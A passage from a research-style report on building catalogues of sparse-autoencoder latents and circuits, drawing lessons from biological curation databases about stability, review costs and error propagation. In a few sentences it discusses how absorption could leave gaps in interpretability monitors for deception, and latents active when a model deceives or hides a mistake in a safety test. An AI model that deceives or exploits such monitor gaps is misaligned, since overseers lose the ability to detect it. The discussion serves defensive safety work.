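The latents that fail to recur may matter less than their number suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They classed each latent in one SAE as stable if at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs had a close match, and unstable if at most 5 per cent did. About 8,600 latents were stable, 1,600 were unstable, and the rest were in between. These results look much better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the dictionary was smaller and the test was easier because it compared only decoder directions.

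Gerasimov and colleagues then switched off groups of latents and measured how much the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions worsened. They switched off four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents are active less often. Switching off the stable latents still did far more harm to both. The unstable latents mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automated explanations, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents.

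This is reassuring for anyone who wants to explain a model's typical behaviour, but less so for safety research, where the latent of interest might be active once in a million tokens. Such a latent would contribute almost nothing to the average reconstruction, even if it were important.

Checking for recurrence also revealed a failure that automated explanations did not. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automated explanations of the latents could still score well, but few of the latents recurred across seeds.

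Even the unstable latents tended to lie in the same *subspace*, meaning the set of all directions that one can make by combining a few others. Two people could describe positions on a flat table using different directions, one using north and east and the other north-east and north-west, and still describe the same surface. In a synthetic test, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 invented features in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds rarely agreed on the 20 features, but they agreed on the plane better than chance would predict.

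In GPT-2, the unstable latents share a subspace with an effective size of roughly 450 to 500 dimensions, out of 768 in the layer. Nobody could write a useful label for a region that large, although a person could study a two-dimensional plane and describe what it represents.

### A good reconstruction is not enough

A new dictionary's reconstruction error would give an archive little evidence about whether the latents recur. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. One type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, trained on 50 million tokens, reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference did, but only 29 per cent of its latents matched the reference by Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. With 5 million tokens, the reconstruction was still only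 modestly worse, but 2 per cent of the latents matched.

The looser matches could be misleading. In another pair of SAEs, the algorithm matched a latent for the word "average" with one for mathematical formatting and LaTeX code. If a database copied labels from one dictionary to the next based on such matches, it would create errors that would not show up in any reconstruction score.

### Could better training solve the problem?

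Some of the instability comes from how researchers train SAEs, and they can reduce it. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, the older kind of SAE, which is trained with a penalty on the sum of its latents' activity, had about 81 per cent stable latents and only 0.3 per cent unstable ones. It reconstructed the activations less accurately, accounting for 83 per cent of their variation, compared with 89 per cent for a Top-k SAE with about as many active latents. For a reference catalogue, the stability might matter more than the lost accuracy.

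In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights. Across three seeds on a small Pythia model, the share of live latents that recurred rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. However, about 90 per cent of the latents died. In the SAEs they examined most closely, the number of live latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of recurring latents rose only from at most 330 to about 600. The penalty therefore removed more latents that did not recur than it added latents that did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller dictionary would give much of the same benefit, but they did not test this.

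*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) changes the encoder instead. A normal encoder estimates all the latents' activations in one step. The paper's method searches for the best combination of latents separately for each input, which takes more computing but provides better information for training the dictionary. On real models, its dictionaries were 17.6 per cent more consistent across seeds than the average of six kinds of SAE, and its activations were 35.9 per cent more consistent.

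They also tested the method on synthetic data made by adding known features together. It recovered nearly all the features in all 16 settings, including some where ordinary SAEs failed badly. This is good evidence that SAEs can disagree even when there is a correct set of features to find. It can't show that a language model has such a set, because the researchers built the synthetic data from separate features.

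### Splitting and absorption

Even a latent that recurs with every seed depends on the size of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents. Some latents in the larger dictionaries captured information that the smaller ones had missed, and others described in finer detail what the smaller ones had already captured.

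*Feature splitting* occurs when one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an example in Gemma Scope, where one dictionary had separate latents for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". A catalogue could easily record both as kinds of "starts with L", much as the Gene Ontology links narrow terms to broader ones.

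Larger dictionaries also combine features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so only "blue square" activates. SAE training rewards having fewer active latents, so it favours the second dictionary even though the first is closer to how the model works.

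Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions in the first one's dictionary. A latent for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that no dictionary size gives the correct units, and advised researchers to choose whichever size suits their task. "Einstein" could therefore be a good catalogue entry without being a basic part of the model.

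Absorption is more dangerous because it makes a label wrong in places that nobody would expect. In a Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin and colleagues studied latent 6510, which is active on most words that begin with S but not on "short". Another latent, 1085, responds to "short" and also supplies the information that the word begins with S. The page for latent 6510 gives no sign of this exception.

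The sparsity penalty causes this. Imagine that "starts with S" and "short" are two directions at right angles, and that the word "short" activates each with a strength of 1. If an SAE has a separate latent for each direction, its penalty is 2λ. If it instead has one latent pointing halfway between them, that latent reproduces the same activity with a strength of √2, and the penalty is only about 1.4λ. Training therefore favours the combined latent.

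Chanin and colleagues switched off latent 1085 to confirm that it had taken over, and this strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". When they removed the "starts with S" part of the latent's direction beforehand, switching it off made little difference. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. A monitor that relied on a latent for deception could have similar gaps, so a label should come with a list of cases where the latent should be active but isn't.

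### Circuits depend on the analyst's choices

To find a circuit, a researcher must choose how to score each connection, what to replace switched-off parts with, and how to measure success. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested how much these choices matter when GPT-2 Small identifies who receives something in a sentence. The study tried 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published methods, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and location in the model, like one a company might file with a regulator.

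Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement described a widely distributed circuit in the early layers, and the second most common described a small circuit in the late layers. Using the same measure of success throughout reduced the disagreement only to 59 per cent.

Mahale also reports that the median pair of circuits shared just 4 per cent of their connections, but this figure exaggerates the problem. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 connections, and about 60 per cent were at one of those two extremes. A circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside one of 10,000 shares only 0.1 per cent with it by this measure, although the two are compatible. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, the disagreement fell to 27 per cent. Circuits of a given size also agreed more than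 random ones did. Still, 27 per cent is a lot of disagreement about something as basic as which third of the model contains the circuit. The study covers one model and one task, so the figure could be quite different elsewhere.

How well a circuit explains a model's behaviour also depends on the choice of prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made several versions of each of four tasks and checked whether a circuit found on one version explained the model's behaviour on another. In only 43 of 136 pairs of versions, the circuit from each version also worked on the other. In one task, a model reads which object is in which box and then has to recall one of the objects. The circuit for recalling the first object scored 0.93 on that version, where 1 means matching the full model, but 0.27 when the question was about the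 eighth object. Listing it in a database as a "circuit for recalling objects" would therefore overstate what it explains.

A circuit can score well and still combine more than one mechanism. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with box problems, the usual method returned one circuit that was largely two circuits joined together. It scored 0.92 on the addition problems and 0.70 on the box problems. They suggest grouping prompts by which parts of the model matter for each prompt, then searching for a circuit in each group.

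*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy. The method repeats the search on many random subsets of the prompts, keeps the components that nearly every search includes, rejects those that nearly every search leaves out, and marks the rest as undecided. A theorem guarantees that the decisions to keep or reject a component would stay the same if a limited number of prompts were added, removed or replaced. For example, if each search drops 90 per cent of the prompts on average and the method requires more than 90 per cent agreement, these decisions hold for up to four such changes, at whatever level of statistical confidence the researcher chose.

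The circuits that remained were smaller, with up to 80 per cent fewer connections in language models, and at least as accurate. The guarantee doesn't cover changing the measure of success, the change that mattered most in Mahale's study. But a catalogue could apply the same idea to any choice in the analysis, and mark a component as undecided when reasonable analyses give different results for it.

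### Models and methods keep changing

All of these tests use a fixed model, but researchers keep moving to new models and change their tools even faster. Barez and colleagues note that new kinds of SAE appear before anyone has properly studied and replicated the existing ones. Many circuit researchers have already moved from SAEs to transcoders, and there is no simple way to convert records of one into records of the other. A natural language autoencoder has no numbered dictionary to register. Barez and colleagues classify the Jacobian lens separately from SAEs, among methods for interpreting a model's intermediate activity.

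Old records could still support claims that outlast a particular model or tool. Neurophysiologists make general claims about types of brain cell even though no two brains are wired alike. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) draws on their example to propose five ways components of different models might correspond. They might do the same job, sit at a similar depth, appear at the same point in training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of the model's weights or activity.

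Trott looked for attention heads that focus on the previous token in nine seeds of each of four sizes of Pythia. These heads emerged at a very similar time, after around 1,000 training steps or two billion tokens, but their positions in the network varied considerably. A catalogue could therefore have a general entry for previous-token heads and list the evidence from each model beneath it. If Pythia fell out of use, researchers could still use the general entry to look for these heads in its successors.

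### Biologists also revise what they catalogue

Genes are a fairer comparison for features and circuits than protein structures, which make biology look tidier than it is. A *gene model* is a proposal about where a gene starts and ends in the DNA and which pieces the cell joins together. As evidence improves, curators may split one gene model in two, merge two into one, or delete one altogether. The Gene Ontology's retired interleukin-14 terms came from a misread gene.

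Even the recorded positions of genes can change. A *genome assembly* is a reconstruction of an organism's DNA from many overlapping fragments. If a new assembly fills a gap near the start of a chromosome, the positions of everything after the gap shift. Researchers who study human DNA therefore state which assembly their positions refer to, and use software to convert positions between assemblies.

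Biologists also group related sequences without insisting on one correct level of detail. Pfam, a database of protein families, puts both kinds of haemoglobin chain in the same family as myoglobin, although their sequences differ greatly. UniProt publishes clusters of sequences at 100, 90 and 50 per cent identity, and users choose the level they need. An interpretability catalogue could treat feature splitting the same way, with narrow clusters for "lowercase l" and "capital L" inside a wider cluster for both.

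These precedents show that a catalogue can be useful while its entries are still changing. But biologists have good reasons to expect their revisions to converge. Each new assembly describes real DNA more accurately, and the members of a protein family resemble one another because they evolved from a common ancestor. Latents that match across seeds also have a common cause, the model that both SAEs were trained to describe. However, there may be no fact about whether "Einstein" or "scientist" is the proper unit, in which case researchers could keep revising that part of the catalogue without getting closer to a final version.

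### What should a catalogue register?

An archive should register whole dictionaries exactly as researchers produced them. Each latent can have its own reference number, as long as nobody takes the number to mean the latent is a real feature of the model.

A knowledgebase should instead have one entry for each cluster of matching latents from different seeds. The entry would give a label, the members of the cluster, and the number of dictionaries in which curators or software found a match. This would also save curators work, because they could check each label once instead of in every dictionary.

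Few public dictionaries come in several seeds, which is the main obstacle to testing whether a latent recurs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, so nobody can tell from that collection alone whether the "dashboard" latent would recur. Testing this would require training more dictionaries for the same layer, though perhaps not many. With four more, a latent with an even chance of reappearing in each would appear in all four only about 6 per cent of the time. Four extra training runs for each of the most widely used layers would be a reasonable start.

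The catalogue would also need a better definition of a match. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) paired latents from SAEs for two image models, removed each latent's contribution in turn, and compared the effects on the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the first effect. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the partners.

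Li also found a cheaper test that gave the wrong prediction for at most 1.3 per cent of the pairs in any setting. It compares what the two latents add at the layer itself:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two decoder directions, ρ measures how well their activations agree across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. The test predicts a pass if the error is at most 0.25. By this standard, the usual cosine threshold of 0.7 is lenient. Even if two latents are active on exactly the same tokens, so that ρ is 1, a cosine of 0.7 gives an error of at least 0.51. To pass, they need a cosine of at least about 0.87. Curators could use 0.7 to find possible matches, but they should apply this test before giving two latents a shared label.

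A subspace should have its own entry when it is small and has a clear meaning. Leask and colleagues mention earlier work on a group of GPT-2 latents that together represent the days of the week as a circle. Labelling each latent separately would miss the circle, so one entry for the group would be more useful. The large region that GPT-2's unstable latents share is better recorded in a note on the dictionary.

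Latents that appear in only one dictionary can stay in the archive with their automated explanations, marked as not yet matched. They take little storage space, and one of them may be the rare latent that a safety researcher needs. If a latent in a new dictionary matches one of them, the software can create a cluster and queue it for a curator.

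## Who writes the annotations, and at what cost?

A queue of latents for curators would soon be very long, and Wood, Jeffryes and colleagues estimate in *Empowering biological knowledgebases* (2026) that only about 100 to 200 people worldwide curate the biological literature full time. Databases therefore also use software, volunteers, paper authors and, most recently, language models. These cost less per annotation, but most still depend on professional curators at some point.

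### How a paper gets into Swiss-Prot

Researchers reported that variants of the gene for the protein DENND1B were associated with asthma. The curators of Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part of UniProt's knowledgebase, at first left the finding out because they thought the evidence was insufficient. By the time they updated the protein's entry in 2016, other groups had published new results, so they added the link to asthma and cited both papers.

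*On expert curation and scalability* (Poux, Arighi and colleagues, 2017) describes how curators select papers. A curator usually starts with a protein and searches for papers about it, using a tool that highlights the names of genes, proteins and species. Most of the results are off topic, repeat what the protein's entry already contains, review other people's work or offer weak evidence. The abstract is often enough to rule a paper out. The curator reads the promising papers in full, tries to reconcile any conflicting results, and summarises the findings in the entry.

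Five curators recorded these decisions for six months. Of the 4,680 papers they evaluated, 814 (17 per cent) were new and worth curating. From this, Poux and colleagues estimate that Swiss-Prot's curators look at 50,000 to 70,000 papers a year to curate 8,000 to 10,000. They also checked a random sample of 500 biomedical papers, found only 10 that needed full curation, and concluded that experts can keep up with the literature.

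That may be true for UniProt, but the amount of work also depends on how much each paper covers. *PomBase in 2026* reports that small-scale studies of fission yeast now cover about three times as many genes per paper as in 2000. PomBase has two curators and has yet to curate about a third of the papers it could.

The best-known estimate of curation costs comes from *How much does curation cost?* (Karp, 2016). EcoCyc, a database for the bacterium *E. coli*, spent $2.1 million over five years to curate 9,606 papers, or $219 per paper. Some of its curators worked in Mexico and Australia, and Karp estimates that the figure would have been about $320 if they had worked at an American university. Both figures include managing the curators but leave out the website, software, quality assurance and outreach.

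Karp was responding to NIH officials who worried about the cost of curation. He compared the $219 with a research grant that provides $250,000 and produces one paper each year. On that assumption, curation adds less than 0.1 per cent to the cost of the research. This is a good argument for paying for curation, though a funder still has to pay the whole $2.1 million.

How long a paper takes to curate depends heavily on what the curator has to extract. Curators at CTD, a database of how chemicals affect genes and diseases, normally spent about 20 minutes on an article. In a test for the drug company Pfizer, they averaged 4.2 minutes, according to *A CTD–Pfizer collaboration*. Those articles were mostly about chemicals and diseases and said little about genes. Interpretability researchers could similarly save time by asking reviewers one narrow question about each latent.

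### Software annotates most proteins

Most known proteins have no paper about them for a curator to read. *The PROSITE database for protein families, domains, and sites* recounts that Swiss-Prot began in 1986 and that its automatically annotated counterpart, TrEMBL, followed in 1996. The two merged to form UniProt's knowledgebase in 2003.

Expasy's *UniProtKB/Swiss-Prot protein knowledgebase release 2026_04 statistics* (2026) lists 576,073 reviewed entries in November 2026. TrEMBL, which holds the unreviewed entries, had 202,556,314 in January (UniProt, 2026), or about 350 for every reviewed one. UniProt has been reducing the number of unreviewed entries. *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome* counts 58.8 million due for removal in the following release, which would leave roughly 140 million.

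Software annotates these entries largely by applying rules. If a new sequence belongs to a known protein family, a typical rule might assign it the function that experiments established for other members. UniProt also uses a language model called ProtNLM to suggest protein names, according to the International Society for Biocuration's *Biocuration Insights*.

Once a rule exists, applying it to another million proteins takes very little effort, but the rules depend on expert work. Wood and colleagues report that 1.2 million Gene Ontology annotations, which curators made from experiments, support more than a billion others. On average, each supports over 800 others, and a mistake in one can spread to just as many.

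Even a reviewed entry may rest on an inference. In Swiss-Prot, 21.2 per cent of entries have direct evidence that the protein exists. For another 66.9 per cent, curators infer its existence from related proteins. "Reviewed" means that a curator has evaluated the entry, so users need to look at the evidence to find out what has been tested.

### Open wikis and direct requests to authors

In *Crowd-sourcing and author submission as alternatives to professional curation* (2016), Karp reviewed about 20 years of attempts to save money by having volunteers write annotations, and found that open invitations nearly always failed. EcoliWiki asked *E. coli* researchers to add what they knew, and its director promoted it persistently at conferences. An average of 46 people a year updated its pages between 2007 and 2010, but only 10 a year did from 2013 to 2015.

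Gene Wiki did much better. It created Wikipedia pages for human genes, and 6,830 editors wrote 1.42 million words for them. But they wrote ordinary prose rather than choosing terms from an ontology, so software can't easily analyse their contributions. Wikipedia also already had readers and editors, while a specialist wiki would have to attract its own.

Databases have had more success when they ask a particular author about a particular paper.

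| Database | What it asks authors to do | Response |
|---|---|---|
| FlyBase | List the genes studied and the types of data | 44% over nine months |
| WormBase | Check and complete a form filled in by software | About 26% in mid-2021, up from 21% |
| PomBase | Annotate the paper's results | 18% in 2013, 50% by February 2019, 57.2% by December 2025 |

Karp gives the FlyBase figure and notes that the rate fell to 35 per cent when FlyBase wrote to authors 2 to 13 months after publication. The requests still saved FlyBase's curators two or three months of work a year. The WormBase figures come from *WormBase in 2022*, and PomBase's earlier figures from *Community curation in PomBase*. The databases don't all count responses the same way. PomBase's latest figure, for instance, is the share of authors who accepted a request, some of whom may not have finished the work.

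Surprisingly, PomBase asks authors for the most work and gets the highest response rate. Fission yeast researchers are a fairly small community with monthly online seminars, and PomBase has been asking them for annotations for more than a decade, so familiarity may matter more than convenience. Its online tool, Canto, guides authors through choosing genes and ontology terms. A curator then checks every paper. Since 2012, authors have contributed about a quarter of the annotations from small-scale studies.

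Karp objects that having authors annotate their own papers may only move the cost from curators to authors, who are also paid and have to learn each database's rules. A curator might also catch a mistake in the paper that its author would copy into the database. These are good reasons to keep the curator's check. But authors already know what they did, so answering a few questions probably takes them less time than a curator would need to work out the answers.

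### Language models as first readers

Curators can also have a language model read papers first. In *GOFlowLLM* (2026), Green, Ontiveros-Palacios and colleagues tested this on papers about microRNAs, short molecules that cells use to silence genes. The Gene Ontology's curators already had a flowchart for choosing among three terms, depending on how the silencing works. The researchers turned each step into a yes-or-no question and had the model, QwQ-32B, answer it from the paper being annotated, give its reasoning and extract the supporting passage.

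The system processed 6,996 articles in 58 hours, about 30 seconds each, and proposed 2,538 annotations. Curators checked its output for 60 papers and judged it correct for 52, or 86.7 per cent. It was right in 39 of the 42 cases where it assigned the term for silencing by destroying the gene's messenger RNA, but in only 5 of the 10 where it assigned the term for silencing by blocking translation, so the average would lead curators to trust the second kind of annotation too much.

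The researchers also ran the system on ten papers that curators had annotated under older guidelines. It reproduced only three of the old annotations, yet curators judged nine of its ten answers correct under the current rules. Agreement with outdated labels can therefore be a poor measure of accuracy.

Other systems miss more than they get wrong. Wood and colleagues' FuncFetch uses GPT-4 to extract the substances that enzymes act on. In one test, 86 per cent of what it extracted was correct, but it found only 64 per cent of what it should have. *Leveraging generative AI to assist biocuration of medical actions for rare disease* (2025) describes the opposite approach, a tool that deliberately returns too many candidates and leaves experts to reject the bad ones.

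Even a mediocre tool can save time if its suggestions are easy to check. In *Can we replace curation with information extraction software?*, Karp mentions an older program that scored only about 0.5 out of 1 on a combined measure of errors and omissions. It still made curators 2.5 times as fast at one database and 10 times as fast at another.

GPT-4 and QwQ-32B are far behind today's best models, so these trials probably understate what AI can do now. Even so, curators must review GOFlowLLM's annotations before they enter the Gene Ontology, and PomBase plans to require the same review for any data that AI extracts. Wood and colleagues argue that the main cost of developing an AI curation system is now evaluating it, because people still have to rate its output.

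### What would it cost to check 50 million latents?

For simplicity, suppose that all 50 million entries in Neuronpedia's search are latents with automated explanations. If a person spent five minutes on each, reading passages that activate it strongly and weakly and trying a few new ones, the review would take about 4.2 million hours, or about 2,450 years for one person working 1,700 hours a year. If all of the world's full-time literature curators stopped working on biology to do this instead, they would need 12 to 25 years.

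Reducing the time to one minute would still leave 833,000 hours, or 490 person-years, of work. In one minute, a reviewer could do little more than check whether a label looked plausible.

The table compares this with the cost of using language models. The prices and amounts of text are illustrative assumptions.

| Task | Assumption for each latent | Cost for 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| A cheap model writes an explanation | 2,000 tokens at $0.20 per million | $20,000 |
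| A stronger model tests the explanation | 100,000 tokens at $2 per million | $10 million |
| A person reviews it | 5 minutes at $50 an hour | $208 million |

Under these assumptions, having a person review a label costs about 10,000 times as much as writing it. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, review would still cost about 1,000 times as much.

The middle row is possible because a latent's label is quick to test, unlike most biological annotations. A model can write new passages, predict which ones will activate the latent, and check the predictions. It can also switch the latent off and see what changes. An archive could run such tests on far more latents than people could review. These tests aren't sufficient by themselves, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that explanations can score well even for a network with random weights.

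### Which latents should people check?

Suppose an archive could pay five full-time reviewers. At five minutes per latent, they could check about 102,000 a year, or 0.2 per cent of the collection. They could choose them using a rough measure of how much each minute of review is worth:

priority = p × n × c / t

Here p is the chance that the label is seriously wrong, n is the number of uses that depend on it, c is the harm a mistake does in each use, and t is the minutes needed to check the label.

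If a latent appears in 40 published graphs, its label has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, each mistake has a severity of 1, and a check takes five minutes, then its priority is 0.1 × 40 × 1 / 5 = 0.8. Another latent has only one use, helping a monitor detect deception, but a mistake there has a severity of 1,000 and a proper check takes an hour. With the same 10 per cent chance of error, its priority is 0.1 × 1 × 1,000 / 60 = 1.7, so reviewers should check it first. A latent that nobody uses has a priority of zero, however bad its label is.

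The most urgent labels to review are therefore those in monitors and other safety tools, followed by those that published results depend on. The five reviewers may be able to check the second group in less than a year. If each of the 7,000 graphs that users had made by August 2025 depended on ten labels, there would be at most 70,000 latents to review.

The people who make the graphs could do much of this work. They have usually looked at the important features already, so Neuronpedia could show them the labels when they publish a graph and ask them to confirm or correct each one. *WormBase 2024* describes a similar form, where software first lists the genes and types of data in a paper and the author then checks the list. Interpretability researchers might respond about as often as biologists do, especially if they are asked when they upload the graph rather than months later.

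An archive could also compare explanations from two different models and send a person the cases where they conflict. In *Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines* (2026), software compared GPT-4o's annotations with existing ones, and curators reviewed only those that didn't match exactly. Reviewers should still check a sample of the cases where the models agree, since both could make the same mistake. Checking 1,000 of these labels, chosen at random, would take about 83 hours and show how often the unreviewed ones are wrong, to within about three percentage points.

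UniProt faced a similar choice over which unreviewed proteins to keep. UniProt (2025) announced that it would keep proteins that belong to a selected set representing a species, and others that have experimental annotations or important data such as a three-dimensional structure. This sensibly reduces duplication, but it favours what biologists have already studied. *UniProt data pruning* reports that UniProt was keeping 62.5 per cent of the entries for animals, plants and other eukaryotes, compared with 22.6 per cent for archaea, many of which are known only from DNA in the environment.

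If reviewers always followed the priority formula, they would also neglect rare latents that nobody had yet found a use for. They could set aside perhaps a tenth of their time for latents that are rarely active on ordinary text but become active when a model deceives someone or hides a mistake in a safety test. That would cover about 10,000 latents a year. The rest should stay searchable and be clearly marked as not reviewed by a person.

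## How do wrong annotations spread, and what catches them?

When software labels new entries by copying from old ones, it copies the mistakes too. *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* describes 99 protein entries with "putative" misspelled as "Putaitve" in their descriptions. Sixty-two of them belonged to eight families of similar proteins, so software had evidently copied the description from one relative to another. The typo was harmless, but wrong function annotations spread the same way and are much harder to spot.

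### How copying multiplies mistakes

When researchers sequence a new genome, software typically looks for the most similar protein already in the database and gives the new protein its label. The new label can be wrong because the old one was wrong or because the new protein does something else. Either way, a third protein may later get its label from the second. Gilks, who models how errors spread through protein databases, calls the results "chains of misannotation".

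Suppose that 10 per cent of the original labels are wrong, and that each round of copying turns 5 per cent of the remaining correct labels into wrong ones. If wrong labels never become right by accident, the share of correct labels after n copies is:

0.90 × 0.95ⁿ

By this calculation, 85.5 per cent of labels are right after one copy, about 70 per cent after five and 54 per cent after ten. Correcting every original label would raise the five-copy figure to only 77 per cent, and only if the corrections reached all the copies. Shortening the chain would help more. If software copied only from tested proteins, every label would be one copy from the evidence, and 85.5 per cent would be right. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the nearest tested protein is often a more distant relative.

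Both remedies require a record of where each label came from, and databases often don't have one. Bell, Collison and Lord (2013), in *Can Inferred Provenance and Its Visualisation Be Used to Detect Erroneous Annotation?*, traced sentences that recur across UniProt entries and found a great deal of reuse, often with no indication of which entry had the sentence first. *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* explains that databases usually update linked records automatically, but if nobody recorded that a label was copied from another entry, a correction to that entry never reaches the copy.

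### How many labels are wrong?

Schnoes, Brown and colleagues checked 7,255 protein sequences labelled as members of 37 well-studied enzyme families (*Annotation Error in Public Databases*, 2009). The sequences came from four databases: Swiss-Prot, which curators review; TrEMBL and GenBank's protein collection, where software assigns most labels; and KEGG, a database of metabolic pathways. The researchers checked whether each sequence fitted the broad group and specific family in its label, had the parts that the reaction needs, and resembled known members of the family closely enough.

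In Swiss-Prot, the error rate was close to zero for most families. In the other three databases, it averaged between 5 and 63 per cent, depending on the broad group of proteins. For 10 of the 37 families, more than 80 per cent of the labels in at least one database were wrong. Later laboratory results agreed with the analysis for 26 of 27 proteins, so the method seems reliable. But these families were harder to label than average because each has close relatives that carry out different reactions, so the figures don't apply to proteins in general.

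The errors had also become more common. Almost none of the sequences added to GenBank's collection in 1993 were mislabelled, compared with about 40 per cent of those added in 2005. One protein labelled "mandelate racemase" was almost certainly a different enzyme, fuconate dehydratase. Eleven very similar proteins had the same label, probably because software had copied it.

About 85 per cent of the errors in GenBank's collection were *overpredictions*, labels more specific than the evidence supported. The evidence was enough to place a protein in a broad group, but the software also assigned it a particular reaction. Schnoes and colleagues recommend labelling such proteins only with their broad group. Many proteins would then have vague labels, but these would do less damage than wrong ones when software copies them.

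When Schnoes and colleagues rechecked 111 of the wrong labels in GenBank's collection, 96 per cent were unchanged. GenBank is an archive, so the labels belong to the researchers who submitted them, and its staff can't simply replace them. Curators make mistakes too. The curated database Swiss-Prot listed the wrong function for a soybean protein, although a published experiment had already identified the right one.

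A later laboratory study suggests that the problem has continued. In *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, Rembeza and Engqvist (2021) chose 122 proteins from one class of enzymes in BRENDA, a large enzyme database, and could produce 65 of them in a testable form. Many did not carry out the expected reaction, and some carried out a different one. From these results and the proteins' structure, they estimated that at least 78 per cent of the class had the wrong label in 2017 and 87 per cent in 2019. The class nearly tripled in size over that time, while the number of proteins with the expected structure fell by 11.

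Rembeza and Engqvist suspect that some of these errors began when researchers mistook one newly discovered enzyme for an oxidase. The errors are all in one class, which probably has an unusually high error rate. Across all of BRENDA, about 18 per cent of sequences had so little in common with any tested enzyme in their class that their labels were doubtful.

Better software may not be enough to fix this. *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* examined predictions for more than 450 *E. coli* proteins of unknown function. The models mostly failed to find new functions and made basic logical errors that human annotators avoid by using what biologists already know.

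### Evidence codes, review stars and validation reports

The Gene Ontology attaches an *evidence code* to each annotation to show what kind of evidence supports it. "Inferred from Direct Assay" means an experiment tested the function directly. "Inferred from Sequence Similarity" means a curator relied on the protein's resemblance to another, and "Inferred from Electronic Annotation" means software assigned the term without a curator checking it. Users who want only experimental results can filter out the rest, and software can avoid copying annotations that were themselves copied.

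The codes do separate better labels from worse ones. Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007), in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, added errors to a copy of the database at known rates. They measured how each rate affected the agreement between annotations of similar proteins, then used the results to estimate how many errors the original database contained. They estimated that 49 per cent of annotations based on similarity were wrong, compared with 13 to 18 per cent of the others. The data are from 2006 and the method is indirect, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than the figures themselves.

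ClinVar, an American archive of reported links between human genetic variants and disease, also shows how far a claim has been through review. Laboratories submit their own classifications of a variant, such as "pathogenic" or "benign", and ClinVar gives the combined record up to four stars:

| Stars | Meaning |
|---|---|
| None | No submitter has supplied the criteria behind the classification |
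| One | One submitter has supplied criteria, or several have but they disagree |
| Two | Several submitters have supplied criteria and agree |
| Three | An expert panel has reviewed the variant |
| Four | The classification comes from a practice guideline |

When laboratories disagree about a variant, ClinVar marks the classifications as conflicting and shows all of them, without averaging or choosing the majority view. If an expert panel later reviews the variant, the panel's classification becomes the main one, and the earlier submissions remain visible. But two laboratories that read the same weak paper can agree and earn two stars, so the stars measure review and agreement more than evidence.

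The Protein Data Bank can go further, because it has the measurements behind its structures. Its early checks covered the format of each file and the chemistry of the model, but not whether the model fitted the X-ray data. According to Berman and colleagues, this changed because the archive began to require the measurements in 2008 and because people came to suspect that some of its structures were fraudulent. The archive's managers set up a task force led by the crystallographer Randy Read, which ran candidate checks on the whole archive, then about 70,000 entries, to find out which results were normal.

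The resulting validation report uses sliding scales to show how a structure ranks on each main check, both against the whole archive and against structures with a similar level of detail. It also flags problems such as a small molecule that fits the measurements poorly. Many journals now require authors to submit the report with their papers, so reviewers see the problems before publication.

Interpretability could use all three defences. Neuronpedia already records the method and language model behind each automated explanation, which is a basic evidence code, but it has no codes for the results of testing a label. It shows rival explanations side by side without marking conflicts. To mark them, it would need a way to tell which labels contradict each other, since "citation numbers" and "say 8" can both be right about the same latent.

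An archive of dictionaries could produce something like the sliding scales by ranking each dictionary against others for the same layer on reconstruction error, share of dead latents and recurrence across seeds. Users could see from a poor rank where to be careful, though it would not prove that the dictionary was useless.

The comparison with copied protein labels is less close, because on Neuronpedia a language model usually writes each label afresh from the latent's own examples. A wrong label therefore does not spread to neighbouring latents, but a flaw in the method can cause the same mistake in thousands of labels at once. Copying would start if a database carried labels from one dictionary to the next, as it would if it clustered matching latents. Each copied label should then keep a link to the latent on which someone tested it.

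### Labels that fit only the best examples

Automated explanations are also prone to a form of overprediction, because the passages that activate a latent most strongly may have more in common with one another than with the other passages that activate it.

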